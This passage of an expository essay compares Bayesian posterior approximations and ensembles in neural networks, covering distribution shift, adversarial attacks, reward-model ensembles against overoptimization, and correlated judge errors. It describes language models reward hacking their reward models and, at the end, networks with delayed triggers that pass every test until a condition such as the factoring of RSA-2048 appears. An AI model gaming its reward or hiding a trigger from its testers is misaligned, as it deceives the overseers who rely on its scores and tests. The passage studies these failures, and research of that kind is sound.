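The first term is the log loss, and the second is a regularizer that penalizes large parameters. Apart from a constant, the penalty is the negative log of a normal density with mean zero and variance 1/(2c). If that distribution is the prior, the sum has the same form as the two-part code length described earlier, so the parameter setting that minimizes it is the MAP model.

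Poland and Hutter treat a regularized network as static MDL. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) describes standard training as replacing the whole posterior with a single point at its peak. Paul Christiano made the same comparison in the comments on Cohen's post, and expected efficient algorithms to run a single hypothesis most of the time.

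The likeness is loose, though, because parameters vary continuously. A single setting has a posterior density but no posterior weight, and the density can peak far from where most of the weight lies. Under a normal prior with variance one on each of a million parameters, the density is highest at zero, yet nearly all the weight is about 1,000 units from that peak. Measuring the parameters on a different scale can also move the peak, even though the set of possible networks stays the same.

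Training also doesn't search the whole set, as Demski pointed out, and its result depends on the random starting point and the order of the data. The prior is a normal distribution over parameters rather than Solomonoff's prior over programs, so arguments about whether the shortest program is adversarial apply only by analogy. Vanessa Kosoy expects any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian learning under some rich prior. Evan Hubinger replied that an algorithm could do so without inheriting the Bayesian error bounds, and nobody has proved such bounds for ordinary networks.

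A single network can also spread its probability over several possibilities. A language model, for example, has one setting of its parameters but can give substantial probability to several continuations of a sentence, each fitting a different idea of who wrote it. Committing to one network is therefore less drastic than committing to one of the earlier weather hypotheses, each of which had a single fixed forecast.

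### Four ways to approximate the posterior

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of all settings of θ, each weighted by its posterior density. Researchers cannot compute this average exactly, so they approximate it.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws parameter settings from the posterior by simulating a particle that moves through parameter space and spends most of its time where the posterior weight is concentrated. With enough steps the draws become exact, so researchers treat it as the gold standard. But Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) note in *Attacking Bayes* that in practice it is limited to networks with a few hundred thousand parameters.

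Variational inference instead chooses a simple family of distributions, often one that treats all the parameters as independent, and finds the member q that maximizes

(expected ln p(data | θ) under q) − KL(q ‖ prior)

Variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution q, chosen from a simpler family to minimize the KL divergence from q to the posterior. This is much faster than Markov chain Monte Carlo, but if no member of the family resembles the posterior, the result won't either. Monte Carlo dropout, a related method that needs less computation, runs one network several times for each prediction, switching off a random set of units each time, and averages the outputs.

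A deep ensemble is the simplest option. Developers train the same kind of network several times from different random starts and average the predictions. Each member is an approximate MAP solution, so the ensemble averages several local peaks of the posterior rather than sampling from the whole posterior. This difference matters a lot on unfamiliar inputs.

### Averaging language models

Averaging networks helps on ordinary text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a fixed set of 200 million tokens and compared two ways of using unlimited computation, which were to keep enlarging a single, heavily regularized network or to train more and more networks of 300 million parameters and average them. They estimated from fitted curves that the lowest loss a single network could approach was 3.43 nats per token, compared with 3.34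 for the ensemble. An ensemble of only three networks had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single network of any size.

The networks that worked best in a large ensemble were not the best individually. Training each network for longer with a weaker penalty made it overfit more, but lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27. This may be because the data contain many features, each of which is enough for most predictions. A single network tends to learn only some of them, and separately trained networks learn different ones.

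Similarly, in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), four-member ensembles reached losses 0.12 to 0.20 nats lower than the corresponding larger single models and could train for more passes over the data before overfitting.

A single network can keep most of an ensemble's advantage. Kim and colleagues trained one network of 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary network of that size. Someone who uses it acts on a single model that was trained to imitate an average of several.

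These ensembles average the logs of the members' probabilities and rescale, whereas a Bayes mixture averages the probabilities themselves. If four of five networks give an event a probability of 0.5 and the fifth gives it one in ten billion, averaging the probabilities gives 0.40, while averaging the logs and rescaling gives about 0.01. A single member can therefore push an event's probability close to zero, so the earlier guarantee that a hypothesis can move the forecast by at most its weight doesn't hold for this kind of ensemble.

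### The error that averaging cannot reach

Averaging removes only the errors on which the members differ. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measure how large this part is. Let the floor be the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly random. Then

average member's loss − floor = disagreement + (ensemble's loss − floor)

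Averaging reduces the loss by the amount of the disagreement. The last term is error that the ensemble members share, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

Disagreement between networks and the error they share both shrink as networks grow, but the shared error shrinks faster. In one family of models trained on web text, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in parameters reduces disagreement by about 31 per cent and shared error by about 42 per cent. As Hubinger expected, networks trained in the same way behave more alike as they grow, but averaging them still removes a growing share of the remaining error. The size of that share depends on the error floor, which has to be estimated.

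Ensemble members need to be trained separately to get this benefit. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that networks disagree predictably less the longer they share their training before branching off. This counts against ensembles that save compute by fine-tuning several small add-ons to one trained network, and against methods that explore the posterior around a single solution.

It also limits Bayesian methods in general. If every network in the chosen family is too small to represent the truth, the posterior can be narrow and wrong, as in the earlier cases where every hypothesis was false.

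### Inputs unlike the training data

Averaging over the posterior can be worse than using one network when the inputs differ from the training data. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) compared Bayesian networks, sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, with single MAP networks and with ensembles of ten MAP networks. On ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, a Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a MAP network. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the Bayesian network was right 44 per cent of the time and the MAP network 69 per cent.

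The results on handwritten digits were similar. When the images had artificial fog or altered brightness, one version of the Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while the ensemble of MAP networks stayed above 90 per cent accuracy. A Bayesian network trained on handwriting was also nearly 20 points worse than the MAP network at reading photographed house numbers. On a different collection of natural photographs, however, the Bayesian network beat the single MAP network but not the ensemble.

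The cause is easiest to see in the corners of the digit images, which are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, so the parameters that multiply it don't affect predictions on the training data, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Each draw from the posterior therefore has random values for these parameters, while the MAP network has zeros because the penalty pushes every unused parameter to the peak of the prior.

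If noise then brightens a corner pixel, the MAP network's output doesn't change, but every network drawn from the posterior multiplies the pixel's brightness by a random number. In a linear model these random numbers cancel in the average, but neural networks contain units that pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose such a unit receives only this pixel, with brightness x, through a parameter drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Half the draws produce zero and half produce a positive number, so the average output is about 0.4 · s · x, and the noise reaches the next layer even after averaging.

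Izmailov and colleagues extend this proof from constant pixels to any linear combination of inputs that never varies in the training data, such as the difference between two neighbouring pixels that always match. The Bayesian networks did best on rotated and shifted images, which mostly preserve these regularities, while noise breaks them. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because every member is close to a MAP solution.

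Where the training data provide no information, the posterior average can only be as good as the prior. A prior that keeps parameters small in directions where the training inputs hardly vary made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles, but they still did worse than a single network on images with altered contrast. Raising the posterior to a power far above one, the opposite of the slower learning described earlier, improved results for some kinds of noise but made them worse elsewhere.

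All these networks were small because the sampling takes so much computation. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) tests a less computationally demanding approximation for language models, which treats only a small fine-tuned add-on as uncertain. The table gives the percentage accuracy of this approximation, the ordinary MAP add-on, and an average over several checkpoints saved during one training run.

| Test questions | MAP | Average of saved stages | Bayesian add-on |
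|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 77.7 | 78.2 | 81.6 |
| Harder science questions | 67.9 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| Easier science questions | 77.7 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| Computer science | 42.0 | 41.1 | 46.3 |
| Engineering | 41.2 | 38.7 | 37.5 |
| Law | 37.4 | 37.7 | 37.9 |
| Health | 48.3 | 48.2 | 50.6 |

The Bayesian add-on gains up to about four points on six of the seven tests and loses about four on engineering, one of the subjects furthest from its training data. Averaging saved stages of training, which share nearly all their history, makes little difference or gives slightly worse results on most of the tests. These results don't show the collapse that Izmailov and colleagues found in small image networks, but they also don't show reliable protection against unfamiliar questions.

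### Inputs altered by an attacker

An attacker can do more damage to an image classifier's accuracy than random noise can, by changing an image in the direction that most increases the network's loss. The attacker finds this direction from the gradient, which describes how the loss changes with each pixel. The resulting images, called adversarial examples, are altered so slightly that a person would still classify them correctly.

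Carbone and colleagues argued that Bayesian averaging removes the gradient. Their argument assumes unlimited data and very large networks, so that all the networks in the posterior give the same output on every realistic image and can differ only on unrealistic ones. The gradient of each network then points away from the realistic images. Each network has an equally probable counterpart whose gradient points the opposite way, so the average is zero. They tested small networks on handwritten digits and reported that attacks barely worked. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) repeated the claim.

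Feng and colleagues examined the code and found that the attacks had failed because of programming errors. The code averaged the gradients of the separate networks instead of taking the gradient of the loss of their averaged prediction. It also converted scores to probabilities twice, and some of the numbers were so large that the computer rounded many gradients to zero, which gave the attack no direction for changing the input. The corrected attacks gave very different results.

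| Accuracy under a 40-step attack | Originally reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Feng and colleagues then trained their own Bayesian networks with four methods. On digits, the attack reduced all four from about 99 per cent accuracy to between 0.5 and 0.7 per cent. A single ordinary network of the same design fell to 1.1 per cent. The researchers found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks on any of the three image collections.

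They don't dispute the theorem about the limit, but real networks were evidently far from that limit. The attacker in these tests could also see the posterior and searched for changes that fooled the average.

Disagreement between the networks might still have revealed which images were attacked, so that the system could refuse to answer. Feng and colleagues tested this on sets in which half the images were attacked. A perfect detector would score 87.5, a random one 50 and the worst possible one 12.5. Their strongest attack first made the prediction wrong and then made the networks confident in it. On digits, three of the methods scored between 17 and 28. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60, slightly better than chance, but fell to 41 on pictures of clothing. A system that asks for help only when its networks seem unsure would mostly have sent the genuine images to a person and answered the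 attacked ones on its own.

### Optimizing against a panel of reward models

A similar search happens with reward models, though nobody intends it as an attack. A reward model is a network that learns from people's comparisons to score a language model's answers. Developers then train the language model to get high scores, or have it write many answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Both methods find answers that the reward model overrates. After a while, the answers get worse even as the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking.

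Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether five reward models are harder to exploit than one. They used a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, in place of the human judge so that they could measure the true quality of every answer. To imitate human disagreement, they also ran the experiments with a quarter of the training labels flipped. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance.

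Suppose five models score one answer at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all five score another answer at 1.8. The first answer has a mean of 2, so it wins under the plain average, but only because one model scored it at 6. Its lowest score is 1, and its variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 its penalized score is 0. The second answer scores 1.8 under all three rules, so it wins under both the lowest-score rule and the variance penalty. Scores have no fixed maximum, so one ensemble member can dominate the mean, just as the low-weight adversary dominated the mixture's decision by predicting an enormous loss.

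When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. Neither cautious rule overoptimized, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, which optimizes harder, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty on departures from the original model. Used alone, that penalty had to be 20 times as large to prevent overoptimization, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers.

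Training five large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one network with three separate output layers did about as well as an ensemble of three full models.

### Members that share the same mistakes

The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles shared a pretrained network and differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five networks at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 answers was best.

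Diversity in pretraining helped when reward models were used to pick the best of many summaries. A larger model rated the chosen summary above an ordinary one 90 per cent of the time when the five reward models came from different pretraining runs, 87.3 per cent when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3 per cent when there was only one reward model. Combining the scores with the mean or with a more cautious rule made little difference.

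But some errors remained even in the most diverse ensembles. In the training comparisons, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half the answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the judges rewarded quality. When the judges rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

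The reward models give different scores to borderline answers similar to those in their training data. Far from that data, they can all extend the same pattern in the same direction and so all give a high score to an answer that people would dislike. Even the lowest of the five scores is then too high. This is a practical example of the worst-case rule failing because none of the kept hypotheses predicts the harm.

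*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to answer mathematics questions, using the average judgment of four judge models from different families and developers as the reward. This reward was smoother than a single judge's, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

Better reward models haven't removed the shared errors. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models, including the best then available, and still found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards answers in certain positions.

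Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much such correlation costs. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

independent judges. In their test, four judges were worth about 1.5. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

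Searching over more candidate answers can cancel this benefit. For normally distributed errors, the largest overestimate among K candidates grows roughly as √(ln K) times the standard deviation of the judges' mean error. A panel equivalent to 1.5 independent judges reduces that standard deviation by about 18 per cent, but raising the number of candidates from 32 to about 180 increases √(ln K) enough to offset this.

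Afrin and Shihab also prove that disagreement among judges can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose every judge scores a long answer 2 points above a short one. The long answer may be 2 points better, or the judges may all overrate length by 2 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as a verified solution, can show which is true.

In a test on school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab found that an ensemble of five judges chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges on average, a small but statistically detectable improvement. The ensemble more clearly reduced the overestimation of the chosen answers. No other way of combining the scores, including taking the lowest, reliably beat the mean. The small model that wrote the answers was right only 3 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence against the cautious rules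 that worked for Coste and colleagues.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that ensembles of three language models answered medical questions more accurately, and with fewer high-risk errors, than the average of 34 single models. But the ensembles also introduced what the paper calls synchronized failure, in which the members are wrong together. Asking one model the same question up to 20 times and combining the answers did not make the model safe.

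### Networks that wait for a trigger

Every error in these experiments was present from the start, and the researchers could provoke it with the right test. A network that produces errors only from a chosen moment could match the other members on every test input before then, so neither disagreement among the members nor the network's average loss would give any warning. None of the studies in this section built such a network. The consensus experiments described earlier didn't test this case either, because their planted behaviours appeared without delay.

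A direct test would plant a delayed trigger in some members of an ensemble and measure how the ensemble responds when the trigger appears. If the ensemble averaged the probabilities of five networks, a single planted member could shift the average by at most 0.2, but averaging would give no protection if all five had learned the trigger from the same data. The shared preference for lists and long summaries shows that separately trained networks can learn the same unwanted behavior, but it does not show how often they would learn the same trigger.

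Evidence from ordinary testing is also hard to extend to this case. Kosoy argued that if a network fails at random, running it in n simulated environments without a failure limits the chance of failure in use to roughly 1/n. Hubinger answered that a treacherous network would fail only under certain conditions. It might fail only after someone had factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public challenge, and testers can't fake the factors. Kosoy suggested training the network only in synthetic worlds drawn from the same prior as the real one, so that it couldn't distinguish training from use. Hubinger doubted that such a network could compete with one trained on internet text, which could reveal the date.
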